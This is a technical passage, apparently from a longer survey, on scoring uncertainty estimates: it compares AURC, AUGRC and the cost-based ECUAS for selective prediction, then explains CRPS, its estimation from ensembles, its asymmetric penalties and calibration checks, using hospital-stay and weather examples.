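The best reply to Traub and colleagues is that a user who accepts half of the predictions experiences the error rate on that half, which is the selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk a user can expect if the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

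Similarly, AUGRC is half the expected selective risk for a user whose coverage is drawn with probability proportional to coverage, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. AURC puts 10% of its weight on users who accept less than 10% of cases and 50% on users who accept more than half, while AUGRC puts 1% and 75% on these groups. At any one coverage, selective and generalized risk favour the same model, so the dispute is only about how to average over coverages.

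In the ten-case example, the classifier with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has the lower selective risk if the user accepts one, two or three cases. The two classifiers tie at four cases, and the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 is better at every coverage above that. AURC ranks the first classifier higher, which is right for a user who accepts at most three cases and wrong for one who accepts five or more. Most systems that hand doubtful cases to a person are presumably meant to handle most cases themselves, which favours AUGRC. A laboratory that can follow up only its few most promising predictions has more reason to use AURC, although selective risk at very low coverage is noisy because it is calculated from only a handful of cases.

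Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend the emphasis on confident predictions by arguing that these tend to stay accepted as the threshold rises. This is true, but it supports AUGRC just as well. AUGRC counts an error once for each coverage at which the system accepts it, so the error's weight falls linearly with rank. AURC's weights fall more steeply because it also divides by the number of accepted cases, which is justified only if the user cares about the error rate at low coverage.

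Luo and colleagues use AURC to train language models by reinforcement learning. Each right answer earns a reward equal to its AURC weight, and each wrong answer loses the same amount. They added the reward for right answers because plain AURC only penalizes errors, so it would have treated a lucky guess and a confident right answer alike. They report substantially better AURC and selective risk than with training for accuracy or for calibration, on both familiar and new kinds of task. This is evidence that AURC works as a training target, but it doesn't settle whether AURC is the right one, because they judged success largely by AURC itself. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou and colleagues instead report the effect on calibration. Training with the capped weights described earlier gave them better calibration than most existing losses designed to improve it.

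Monotonicity, as Traub and colleagues define it, also assumes that failure AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality. AURC always improves when the model corrects one of its errors, or when an error swaps places with a correct answer ranked below it, because every error has a positive weight that is larger the higher the error is ranked. AURC fails the requirement only when failure AUROC is used to measure ranking quality, because the two measures differ in how they weigh one very confident error against several moderately confident ones. Estienne and colleagues add that failure AUROC is not comparable between systems that give different answers, because different cases then count as errors, as if the systems had been scored on different datasets.

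Some researchers avoid the question by also reporting particular points on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, gives selective risk at coverages of 80% and 90% beside AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead fixes a target error rate, reports how much coverage a system can reach within it, and checks on held-out data that the error rate stays within the bound. Traub and colleagues accept that such figures suit a specific application, but they want a summary over all thresholds for comparing methods. They suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant.

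### Why a curve falls short of the ideal

A poor AURC doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, take the difference at each coverage between the accuracy of a perfect ordering and the accuracy that the model achieves. Averaged over all coverages, this gap is the excess AURC. They then bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

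- Irreducible noise: some cases have labels that nobody could predict from the input.
- Approximation error: the model is too limited to learn the best available rule.
- Ranking error: the confidence score puts cases in the wrong order of their true chances of being right.
- Statistical noise from a finite sample.
- Everything else, such as imperfect training or distribution shift.

Because the sum is an upper bound, the terms don't divide the gap exactly, but they do show that a large excess AURC doesn't necessarily mean the confidence score is bad. Suppose every prediction has the same 20% chance of being wrong because of noise in the labels. No score could usefully rank these cases, so the ranking error is zero. The excess AURC is still 0.179, because it compares the model with a perfect ordering, which would require knowing in advance which labels the noise will flip.

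Rabanser and Papernot also ask whether calibration narrows the gap. Earlier studies disagreed. One argued that calibration can make rejection worse, while Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can help. Rabanser and Papernot answer that it depends on the method, because methods that only rescale the scores can't reduce the ranking error. In their experiments on synthetic, image and language data, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Only methods that used richer features of each case improved the ranking noticeably.

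### Putting a price on rejection

For a developer who wants a better ranking, it is useful that AURC doesn't respond to rescaling. Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw, because users also need to know what a stated confidence of 90% means. Their alternative starts from costs. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs some amount γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, for example, a doctor's review costs a tenth as much as an error. The average cost per case is then

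generalized risk + γ × share of cases rejected

so the quantity that Traub and colleagues average appears again, now with a charge for the rejected cases.

Let u be the model's stated probability that its answer is wrong. A user who believes it will accept the answer if u is at most γ and reject it otherwise. The score is the loss from this decision: γ for rejecting the answer, 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and 0 for accepting a right one. The score is proper because no decision has a lower expected loss than the one based on the true probability, so stating a different probability can't improve the expected score. At a single γ, however, the score depends on u only through whether u exceeds γ. When γ is 0.1, for example, u = 11% and u = 95% get the same score.

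Developers seldom know γ in any case, since it varies from user to user. Estienne and colleagues therefore integrate the score over all rejection costs, giving each a weight proportional to γ^(n−1). When there are many possible answers, the result for one case is

- for n = 0: u if the answer is right, and u − ln u if it is wrong
- for n > 0: u^(n+1) if the answer is right, and u^(n+1) + (1 − u^n) × (n + 1)/n if it is wrong

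ECUAS_n, short for the expected cost of an uncertainty-augmented system, is the average score over the test set. If the true probability of error is p and the classifier states u, the expected score for n = 0 is u − p ln u, which is lowest when the classifier states the true probability, u = p. For example, a classifier that states 5% for cases it gets wrong 20% of the time has an expected score of 0.65 on them, compared with 0.52 if it states 20%.

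The parameter n sets how much weight each rejection cost gets. With n = 0, most of the weight is on low rejection costs, where an error costs many times as much as a review. With n = 1, all rejection costs count equally. As n grows, the weight moves towards γ = 1, where a review costs as much as an error and there is hardly any reason to reject, so ECUAS approaches the ordinary error rate. The table shows the score for a single answer.

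| Stated chance of error | Answer | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | right | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1% | wrong | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 10% | right | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | wrong | 2.40 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| 50% | right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | wrong | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

For n = 1, the formula simplifies to u² for a right answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. ECUAS_1 is therefore the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

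The formulas also connect ECUAS to the two areas. Suppose a model supplies only a ranking, and each case's position is used as its probability of error, so that u = 0.3 for a case with 30% of the population ranked above it. For a large population, substituting this into the formulas gives ECUAS_0 = AURC + 1/2 and ECUAS_1 = 2 × AUGRC + 1/3. Choosing between AURC and AUGRC is therefore like choosing n, and the steeper weights suit users who lose little by rejecting a case. The substitution also illustrates the complaint of Estienne and colleagues, since a case's position in a ranking is usually a very bad estimate of its chance of being wrong.

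### What the calibration experiments found

Estienne and colleagues scored a range of classifiers before and after calibration. Their calibration method multiplies the logarithms of a model's probabilities by one constant and adds a separate constant for each class. They divided each ECUAS value by that of a naive system, which ignores the input and always outputs the class frequencies in the test set. A value of 1 therefore means the classifier did no better than the naive system.

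The cleanest test is VGG19, an image network, on CIFAR-100, because calibration hardly changed its answers. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in groups of similar confidence, fell from 0.197 to 0.044, and its ECUAS_0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50. AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092. Before calibration, a user who trusted the network's probabilities and could easily have errors reviewed would have gained almost nothing from using it, which could not be seen from AURC.

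But the same experiments can also be used to defend AURC. Before calibration, VGG19 had a better AURC than a much smaller network, ResNet20, but a worse ECUAS_0 (0.97 against 0.61). After calibration, VGG19 had the better ECUAS_0 too (0.50 against 0.55). The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10. Someone who intends to calibrate the chosen model anyway would therefore have chosen better by comparing the uncalibrated networks on AURC than on ECUAS_0.

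Estienne and colleagues got a different result with GPT-2, an early language model, which they used to sort news articles into topics (the AG News dataset). Before calibration, its cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class) was 0.814 on the same scale, apparently much better than the naive system. Its ECUAS_0 was 1.005, no better than naive. Cross-entropy improves when the model gives the true topic a substantial probability, even if another topic ranks first, but that doesn't help a user who sees only the top answer and its confidence.

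Estienne and colleagues conclude that this system is useless in practice for classification with a reject option. That is true only for users whose costs are those weighted most heavily at n = 0. On the same outputs, ECUAS_1 was 0.98 and ECUAS_128 was 0.79, so a user who never rejects would do noticeably better than with the naive system. AG News is also a poor example of AURC's insensitivity to calibration, because calibration there changed many of the answers and roughly halved the error rate, and AURC fell from 0.435 to 0.172.

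They then tested language models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They obtained confidence in three ways: from the probability of the generated text, by asking the model whether its proposed answer was true, and by asking it to state a probability. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, AURC was almost equal for text probability (0.025) and stated probability (0.024). ECUAS_0 was 0.27 for text probability and 0.46 for stated probability, because the text probabilities were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. With n = 128, the order reversed, to 0.120 for text probability and 0.109 for stated probability, because the model made slightly fewer errors when it also had to state a probability.

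At least one of the AURC values in this experiment is wrong. The table gives 0.673 for the stated probabilities of Ministral-3-8B, whose error rate was 23.1%. The highest possible AURC at that error rate is 0.57, which occurs when every error is at the top of the ranking. The comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite doesn't have this problem.

The results depended heavily on the correctness labels. Estienne and colleagues found that automatic grading by another language model was often wrong, so they used 455 questions and checked by hand the answers that did not match the reference exactly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated probabilities, switching to the hand-checked labels lowered the measured error rate from 7.3% to 3.7% and ECUAS_0 from 0.47 to 0.19. It also changed which of the three kinds of confidence had the best ECUAS_0. This is the problem Traub and colleagues found with AURC on CIFAR-10.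 A measure that penalizes confident errors without limit is unreliable when the most confident answers are mislabeled.

### What ECUAS requires

ECUAS needs scores that are probabilities of error, so many useful confidence scores, including raw logits and the entropy of the predicted classes, must be converted before ECUAS can assess them fairly. Traub and colleagues make a similar objection to proper scoring rules in general, because their aim is to compare any score that can rank cases. For language models, the right probability can also be hard to obtain, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris". Estienne and colleagues show that the confidence relevant to a user is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, rather than the probability of the one wording the model produced.

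The user also still has to choose the weights. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences, and the results for AG News and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite show that another n can change the conclusion. AURC and AUGRC have fixed weights, which makes them easier to report, but they don't reflect how serious errors are for a particular user.

ECUAS assumes that users will treat the stated probabilities as correct and minimize their expected cost. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be appropriate for users who set the threshold by experiment and don't need to interpret the scores. Luo and colleagues have such users in mind when they argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. But a hospital with no labelled cases from its own wards can't set a threshold by experiment, so it must rely on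 the stated probabilities.

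## How is CRPS computed, and what does it reward?

A model that predicts a quantity can state a whole distribution: for every threshold z, a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. As z increases, F rises from 0 to 1. The outcome y then gives each threshold a right answer, which is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. On a graph, the forecast is a rising curve and the outcome is a step. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the gap between the two at each threshold, squares it and adds up the results:

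CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here 1{z ≥ y} is the step: 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives a patient equal chances of staying 4, 6 or 8 days, and she goes home after 7. The curve and the step differ only between 4 and 8 days.

| Thresholds (days) | Stated probability | Right answer | Squared gap | Width × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
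| 6 to 7 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 7 to 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The CRPS is 7/9 of a day, or about 0.78 days. The gaps are probabilities and the widths are in days, so the score has the same units as the outcome, as *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) points out.

### Distance minus half the spread

The same score has a second form, which is often easier to use:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

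where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. E|X − y| is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and E|X − X′| is the average distance between two draws, which measures how spread out the forecast is. For the patient above, these are 1.67 and 1.78 days, and 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78.

The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. An expected distance is therefore the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability that a threshold separates the two numbers. A threshold below the outcome separates a draw from the outcome with probability F, and separates two draws with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives F − F(1 − F) = F², which is the squared gap at that threshold. Above the outcome, the same subtraction gives (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)², again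 the squared gap.

Without the credit for spread, the score would be improper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a network trains on CRPS, the distance term pulls its predictions towards the median and the spread term pushes them apart. With the factor of ½, the two terms balance when the predicted distribution equals the true one.

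If the forecast is a single number x, every draw equals x, so the spread is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error |x − y|. CRPS can therefore compare a model that states a distribution with one that gives only a single number. For the same reason, *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, treats the scoring of point predictions as a special case.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. Let ω = (y − μ)/σ be the error measured in spreads. Then

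CRPS = σ × [ω(2Φ(ω) − 1) + 2φ(ω) − 1/√π]

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The very first patient in the opening section had a predicted stay of 6 days with a spread of 2, and went home after 9. With ω = 1.5, the score is 2 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 1.99 days. A bare prediction of 6 days would have scored 3. If the patient had gone home after exactly 6 days, the score would have been 0.47 rather than 0, because the model had also put probability on other stays.

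### Thresholds and quantiles

At any single threshold, the squared gap is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether the patient goes home within 7 days. CRPS is therefore the integral of Brier scores over all thresholds. The word "ranked" comes from an older score for ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, defines this ranked probability score the same way, but with a sum over categories instead of an integral.

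An evaluator who cares mainly about long stays can give more weight to thresholds above, say, 14 days. The weighted CRPS remains proper, whereas multiplying the logarithmic score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

CRPS can also be computed from a forecast's quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding, according to the forecast. The quantile loss at level α is α times the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast's α-quantile, or 1 − α times the amount by which it falls short. CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels from 0 to 1.

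Each quantile level corresponds to a kind of user. If reserving a bed for one day too few costs the hospital 19 times as much as reserving it for one day too many, its best reservation is the 95% quantile. For the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days, this is 9.3 days. She stayed 9, so the reservation was 0.29 days too long and the loss is 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.014. A user who minds both errors equally would reserve the median of 6 days and lose 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Twice the average loss over all such users is again 1.99 days. CRPS therefore resembles ECUAS, but it averages over the relative costs of guessing too low and too high instead of the possible costs of a rejection.

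### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Let G be the true distribution. At threshold z, the right answer is 1 with probability G and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared gap is

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G)

Integrating over the thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz

Only the integral of (F − G)² depends on the forecast. It is zero when F equals G and positive otherwise, so CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for the two parts. The divergence is the extra penalty for a wrong forecast, and the entropy is the penalty that remains even for a perfect one.

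For a normal distribution, the entropy is σ/√π, or 0.564σ. In the weather simulation from the opening section, the ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, but their forecasts have variances of 1 and 2, so their expected scores are 0.564 and 0.798. CRPS therefore rewards sharpness among calibrated forecasters.

### Estimating CRPS from samples

Many models give no formula for F, only a set of K samples. Weather services, for example, run a model many times with small random changes and call the resulting set of forecasts an ensemble. The usual estimate replaces both averages with averages over the samples x₁ to x_K:

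(1/K) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|

The double sum runs over K² pairs, but sorting the samples first reduces the work to about K ln K steps.

On average, the estimate is too high by E|X − X′|/(2K). K of the K² pairs match a sample with itself, at a distance of zero, so the average distance between samples is too small and the estimate subtracts too little for the forecast's spread. When the forecast equals the true distribution, its expected CRPS is ½E|X − X′|, so the bias is 1/K of that, or 10% with 10 samples and 2% with 50. This matters when the models being compared have ensembles of different sizes.

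The bias also makes narrow ensembles look better than they should. Suppose the true errors are normal with a spread of 1, and a model draws K samples from a normal distribution centred on its prediction. The expected score is lowest when that distribution has a spread of 0.38 for K = 2, 0.83 for K = 10 and 0.96 for K = 50. A model that trains on this estimate with few samples will therefore become overconfident. (Kelen and colleagues write that the bias makes a model "underconfident", but the calculation points the other way.)

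The fair CRPS removes the bias by dividing the double sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K². With two samples, the score is 0 if the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. Otherwise, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. The fair score assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. A model that violated this assumption could get a perfect score by always placing one sample very low and the other very high. Independent draws from a very wide distribution often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it, so the score penalizes excessive width.

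The assumption that members are independent draws can fail. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) built their 56-member forecasts from four separately trained networks, with exactly 14 members from each. This meant the members were not independent, so the researchers evaluated the forecasts with the biased estimate, although they had trained the networks on the fair one.

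Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, found another weakness in the fair score. If every sample but one equals the outcome, the remaining sample can take any value without changing the score, so training places no limit on it. They thought this was more likely with the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to speed up training. Their "almost fair" CRPS avoids the problem by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. For normal errors and two samples, the best spread under this mixture is 0.95 of the true one, which is only slightly too narrow. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), a later paper on the same weather model, keeps the 95% setting.

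### CRPS as a training loss

Lang and colleagues, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, earlier trained a network to minimize squared error. The best single forecast under that loss is the average of the possible weather patterns, so the network's maps lost fine detail at longer lead times. When they used CRPS as the loss, each ensemble member could be one possible pattern, and the members kept realistic detail. This model beat the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times for forecasts up to about two weeks.

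FGN, the Google DeepMind model that Alet and colleagues describe, is also trained to minimize CRPS, with only two samples for each training case. Its CRPS was lower than that of GenCast, an earlier machine-learning model, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. FGN is also larger than GenCast and combines four networks, but a smaller version with one network still beat GenCast in almost every case.

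CRPS applies to one quantity at a time, so it doesn't reward getting the relations between quantities right. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, each with a correctly stated spread of 2 days. If their stays are independent, the spread of the total is 20 days. If an outbreak lengthens all the stays together, the spread could be as much as 200 days. The forecasts for individual patients, and so the average CRPS, can be the same in both cases. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that separate models for each location could minimize CRPS and still miss every spatial connection. FGN's CRPS for regional averages was nevertheless 8.7% better than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues think this is because all the randomness in a forecast comes from the same 32 random numbers, which forces different places to vary together. If so, the improvement would come from the network's design rather than from the score.

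Strict propriety also doesn't guarantee that training on CRPS produces the best CRPS. It determines which forecast scores best in expectation, but a network learns from limited data and may be unable to represent that forecast. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. They trained copies of it further on energy scores, which raise the distances |X − y| and |X − X′| to a power β, with CRPS as the case β = 1. The copy trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β in the evaluation, including β = 1, while copies trained with larger values did not reliably score best at the β used to train them. They did not isolate the reason, and suggest treating the training score as a setting to tune.

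### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose a model's errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but it states a variance of s² around each prediction. The difference between a draw and the outcome has variance 1 + s², and the difference between two draws has variance 2s². The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v is √(2v/π), so

expected CRPS = √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π

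The table compares this with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast's density at the outcome. The log score exceeds that of an honest forecast by ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2.

| Stated spread s | Expected CRPS | Excess CRPS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.234 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.117 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
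| 2 | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.033 | 0.469 | 0.92 |

Doubling a forecast's spread from its correct value worsens the expected CRPS twice as much as halving it does, whereas the log score penalizes halving about two and a half times as much as doubling. A forecast whose spread is 2.83 times too wide gets the same expected CRPS as a forecast with no spread.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that CRPS penalizes overstating the spread by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor. This holds for distributions of any shape, as long as the forecast and the truth differ only in scale. The excess CRPS is ∫ (F − G)² dz, which stays the same when F and G swap places, so stating a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same excess as stating 1 when the truth is 2. If the second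 case is measured in units twice as large, the truth becomes 1, the stated spread becomes ½, and the excess halves because the horizontal axis shrinks by half. So when the true spread is 1, a stated spread of 2 has twice the excess of a stated spread of ½, and in general a spread of s has s times the excess of 1/s.

The log score has the opposite asymmetry to CRPS for normal, exponential and many other distributions, but not for all. It penalizes both mistakes equally for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. CRPS penalizes a forecast equally whether its centre is too high or too low by the same amount.

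CRPS favours overconfidence when errors in the stated spread are compared as ratios, but not necessarily when they are compared as absolute differences. If the true spread is 1, stated spreads of 0.5 and 1.5 are both off by 0.5, yet the narrower forecast has the larger excess CRPS (0.046 against 0.028). Buchweitz and colleagues use ratios, which are the more natural comparison for spreads, but a developer whose model misstates the spread by a fixed number of days could find that CRPS penalises overconfidence more.

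The two scores differ so much because they penalize surprising outcomes differently. Suppose a prediction misses by 3 days. If the stated spread is 1 day, CRPS is 2.44 and the log score is 5.42. Halving the spread raises CRPS only to 2.72, since it can never exceed the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The log score rises to 18.2, because the density at the outcome is now close to zero. Buchweitz and colleagues note that statisticians disagree about whether an unlimited penalty is desirable. Some think it makes forecasters consider every possibility, while others object that it makes them assign arbitrary tiny probabilities just to avoid it. CRPS is also practical for ensembles because it doesn't require a density.

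### Does the asymmetry change real rankings?

Buchweitz and colleagues compared the scores of ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The four with the widest forecasts each ranked at least as high under the log score as under CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest forecasts each ranked at least as high under CRPS as under the log score, and 1.75 places higher on average. The researchers found a similar pattern in a competition to forecast retail sales.

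These rankings are suggestive, but forecasters with wide and narrow distributions may differ in other ways too. A comparison of 30 climate models isolates the effect of spread better. Buchweitz and colleagues shifted each model's distribution of summer maximum temperatures so that its mean was right at every location. Where the distribution was too wide, they then replaced it with one that was too narrow by the same factor. This reduced the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Where the distribution was too narrow, making it too wide by the same factor reduced the average excess log score for all 30. The simulated distributions differed in shape from the observed ones, so the asymmetry seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

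Buchweitz and colleagues show that weighting the thresholds cannot fully remove the asymmetry, because no weighting can make the score treat opposite shifts equally and also treat halving and doubling equally.

### Accuracy against honest spreads

CRPS combines accuracy and calibration, so a model can make up for a wrong stated spread with smaller errors. For example, suppose one model's errors have a spread of 1 but it states a spread of 0.5, while a second model is calibrated but its errors are 10% larger. Their expected scores are 0.610 and 0.621, so the overconfident model gets the better (lower) score. The next table shows how much larger a calibrated model's errors would have to be for it to score as badly as a model with the wrong spread.

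| Stated spread | Under CRPS | Under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% larger | no finite amount |
| Half the true spread | 8% larger | 124% larger |
| Twice the true spread | 16% larger | 37% larger |

Whether CRPS favors the right model depends on how the forecasts are used. The overconfident model's 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes. A hospital that plans for the median stay would still do better with it, because the median doesn't depend on the spread and the model's errors are smaller. But a hospital that reserves beds up to the stated 95% quantile would do worse. Its expected quantile loss is 0.157 with the overconfident model, 38% more than the 0.113 with the calibrated one. CRPS averages the quantile loss over all levels, and those near the middle, where the spread matters little, outweigh those in the tails. For decisions that depend on the tails, a better measure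 is the quantile loss at the level used, or a version of CRPS that gives the tails more weight.

CRPS also penalizes occasional large errors fairly lightly. Landsgesell and colleagues compare several invented models that predict a single number with no uncertainty. One is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and another is exact except for an error of 2 on one-fifteenth of the range. CRPS equals the mean absolute error for such models, so these two score 0.10 and 0.13, while their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.27.

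### How much does CRPS reward ranking?

CRPS rewards a model for stating wider spreads where its errors are larger, although it has no separate term for ranking quality. Suppose a model's errors are normal, with a spread of 1 day for half of a hospital's patients and 3 days for the other half. The table shows the large-sample values of CRPS and AURC for four ways of stating the uncertainty. The predictions are the same in every row. AURC uses squared error as its loss, and patients with equal stated spreads are ranked in random order.

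| Spreads stated for the two groups (days) | AURC | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2.23 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.49 |
| 2.24 for everyone | 5.00 | 1.21 |
| 3 and 1 | 7.77 | 1.39 |

Stating the same spread of 2.24 days for everyone, which is the right size on average, more than doubles AURC but raises CRPS by only 7%. Dividing the correct spreads by ten leaves AURC unchanged but raises CRPS by 32%, more than reversing their order does. A developer choosing among these rows by CRPS would therefore prefer the constant spread to perfectly ranked spreads that are ten times too small, while choosing by AURC would lead to the opposite preference.

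The 7% also understates what a hospital would lose if it used the constant spread to choose patients for review, since it couldn't identify the harder half. Two models can therefore have similar CRPS even when one ranks patients much better, or when one has a halved spread but slightly smaller errors. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) separates such effects by splitting the average score into parts, one of which measures miscalibration. In the first row, the patients with the larger errors account for three-quarters of the CRPS, even though the model's predicted distribution is right for everyone.

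## How can one tell whether stated uncertainty has the right size?

AURC can't show whether stated uncertainty has the right size, because it uses the uncertainty scores only to rank predictions. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of error-retention curves in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*. CRPS depends on the size of both the spreads and the errors, so to check the spreads, an evaluator has to separate these two effects or compare the spreads with the errors directly.

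### Three forecasters

In the hospital example from the end of the previous section, the errors have a spread of 1 day for half of the patients (the easy half) and 3 days for the rest (the hard half). Forecaster A states these true spreads, B states a tenth of them, and C states √5 ≈ 2.24 days for everyone.

With squared error as the loss, A's AURC is the average height of her risk-coverage curve. Up to a coverage of one half, the system accepts only easy patients, so the selective risk is 1. At a higher coverage c, it is (½ × 1 + (c − ½) × 9)/c = 9 − 4/c. The AURC is therefore 0.5 + 4.5 − 4 ln 2 = 2.23. B ranks the patients identically and gets the same value. C doesn't rank them, so the selective risk is 5 at every coverage.

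AURC therefore ranks B above C, while CRPS ranks C (1.21) above B (1.49). If the hospital must use the spreads as they are to reserve beds, C is the safer choice, since B's 90% intervals contain only 13% of outcomes. If it has labelled cases it can use to correct the spreads, B is the better choice, since its spreads only need to be multiplied by ten.

B's CRPS doesn't reveal what is wrong, since a forecaster with correct spreads and errors 32% larger than A's would score the same.

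### Rescaling the spreads

One way to extract the size from CRPS is to look for the constant that would correct it:

1. Split the labelled cases into two sets.
2. On one set, multiply every stated spread by the same constant k, leaving the predictions alone, and find the k that minimises the mean CRPS.
3. On the other set, calculate the mean CRPS with and without this k.

A best k above 1 suggests that the model is overconfident, and one below 1 suggests that its spreads are too wide. The evaluator needs to test k on separate cases because the best k can't worsen the score on the cases used to find it. If the model supplies samples, the evaluator can multiply each sample's distance from the sample average by k.

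Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, rescale spreads this way but choose the constant that gives the best log score. For normal forecasts, this constant is the root mean square of the standardised errors (or z-scores), which are the errors divided by their stated spreads. They expect many networks to need a constant above 1, because a network that learns its spreads from the training data sees smaller errors there than it will make on new data. In their tests on locating objects in photographs, one constant worked about as well as a much more complex correction. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) uses a simpler rule, which makes the average predicted variance equal the mean squared error.

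The three rules can disagree. The table adds a forecaster D, who states an uncertainty of 3 days for the easy half and 1 day for the hard half.

| Forecaster | Best k by CRPS | Improvement in CRPS | Best k by log score | k that matches the average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 24% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.6% | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.61 | 2.1% | 2.13 | 1 |

D's CRPS is best with narrower spreads and its log score with much wider ones, while its average variance needs no change. The hard patients, whose errors are typically three times the stated spread, dominate the log score. CRPS gives more weight to the easy patients, whose spreads are too wide. Multiplying every spread by the same constant cannot correct their reversed order, and the small improvement in CRPS reflects this.

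The log score and CRPS also differ in how they treat rare large errors. Suppose the stated spread is right for 99% of cases, but the other 1% have errors ten times as large. The best factor k by which to multiply the stated spread is 1.41 under the log score and 1.02 under CRPS. The CRPS value describes the typical case better, but it would mislead a hospital that needs to plan for the worst 1%.

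Reporting k as well as the improvement is useful because CRPS is very flat near its minimum. Stating spreads 10% too small raises the expected CRPS of a normal forecast by only 0.3%. A k of 1.1 is therefore easy to overlook if one compares only the scores, but it may still matter for a decision that depends on the tails.

### Splitting the average CRPS into parts

The other way to extract calibration from CRPS is to decompose its average over a test set:

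mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

Outcome uncertainty is the score from forecasting the overall distribution of the test outcomes for every case, so it depends only on the outcomes. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts would lower the score. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall distribution, so higher discrimination is better.

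The decompositions differ in how they recalibrate. Candille and Talagrand, in 2005, pooled all cases with the same forecast and replaced that forecast with the distribution of their outcomes. This works for the three forecasters if the model predicts the same stay for every patient, because there are then at most two distinct forecasts:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | CRPS |
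|---|---|---|---|---|
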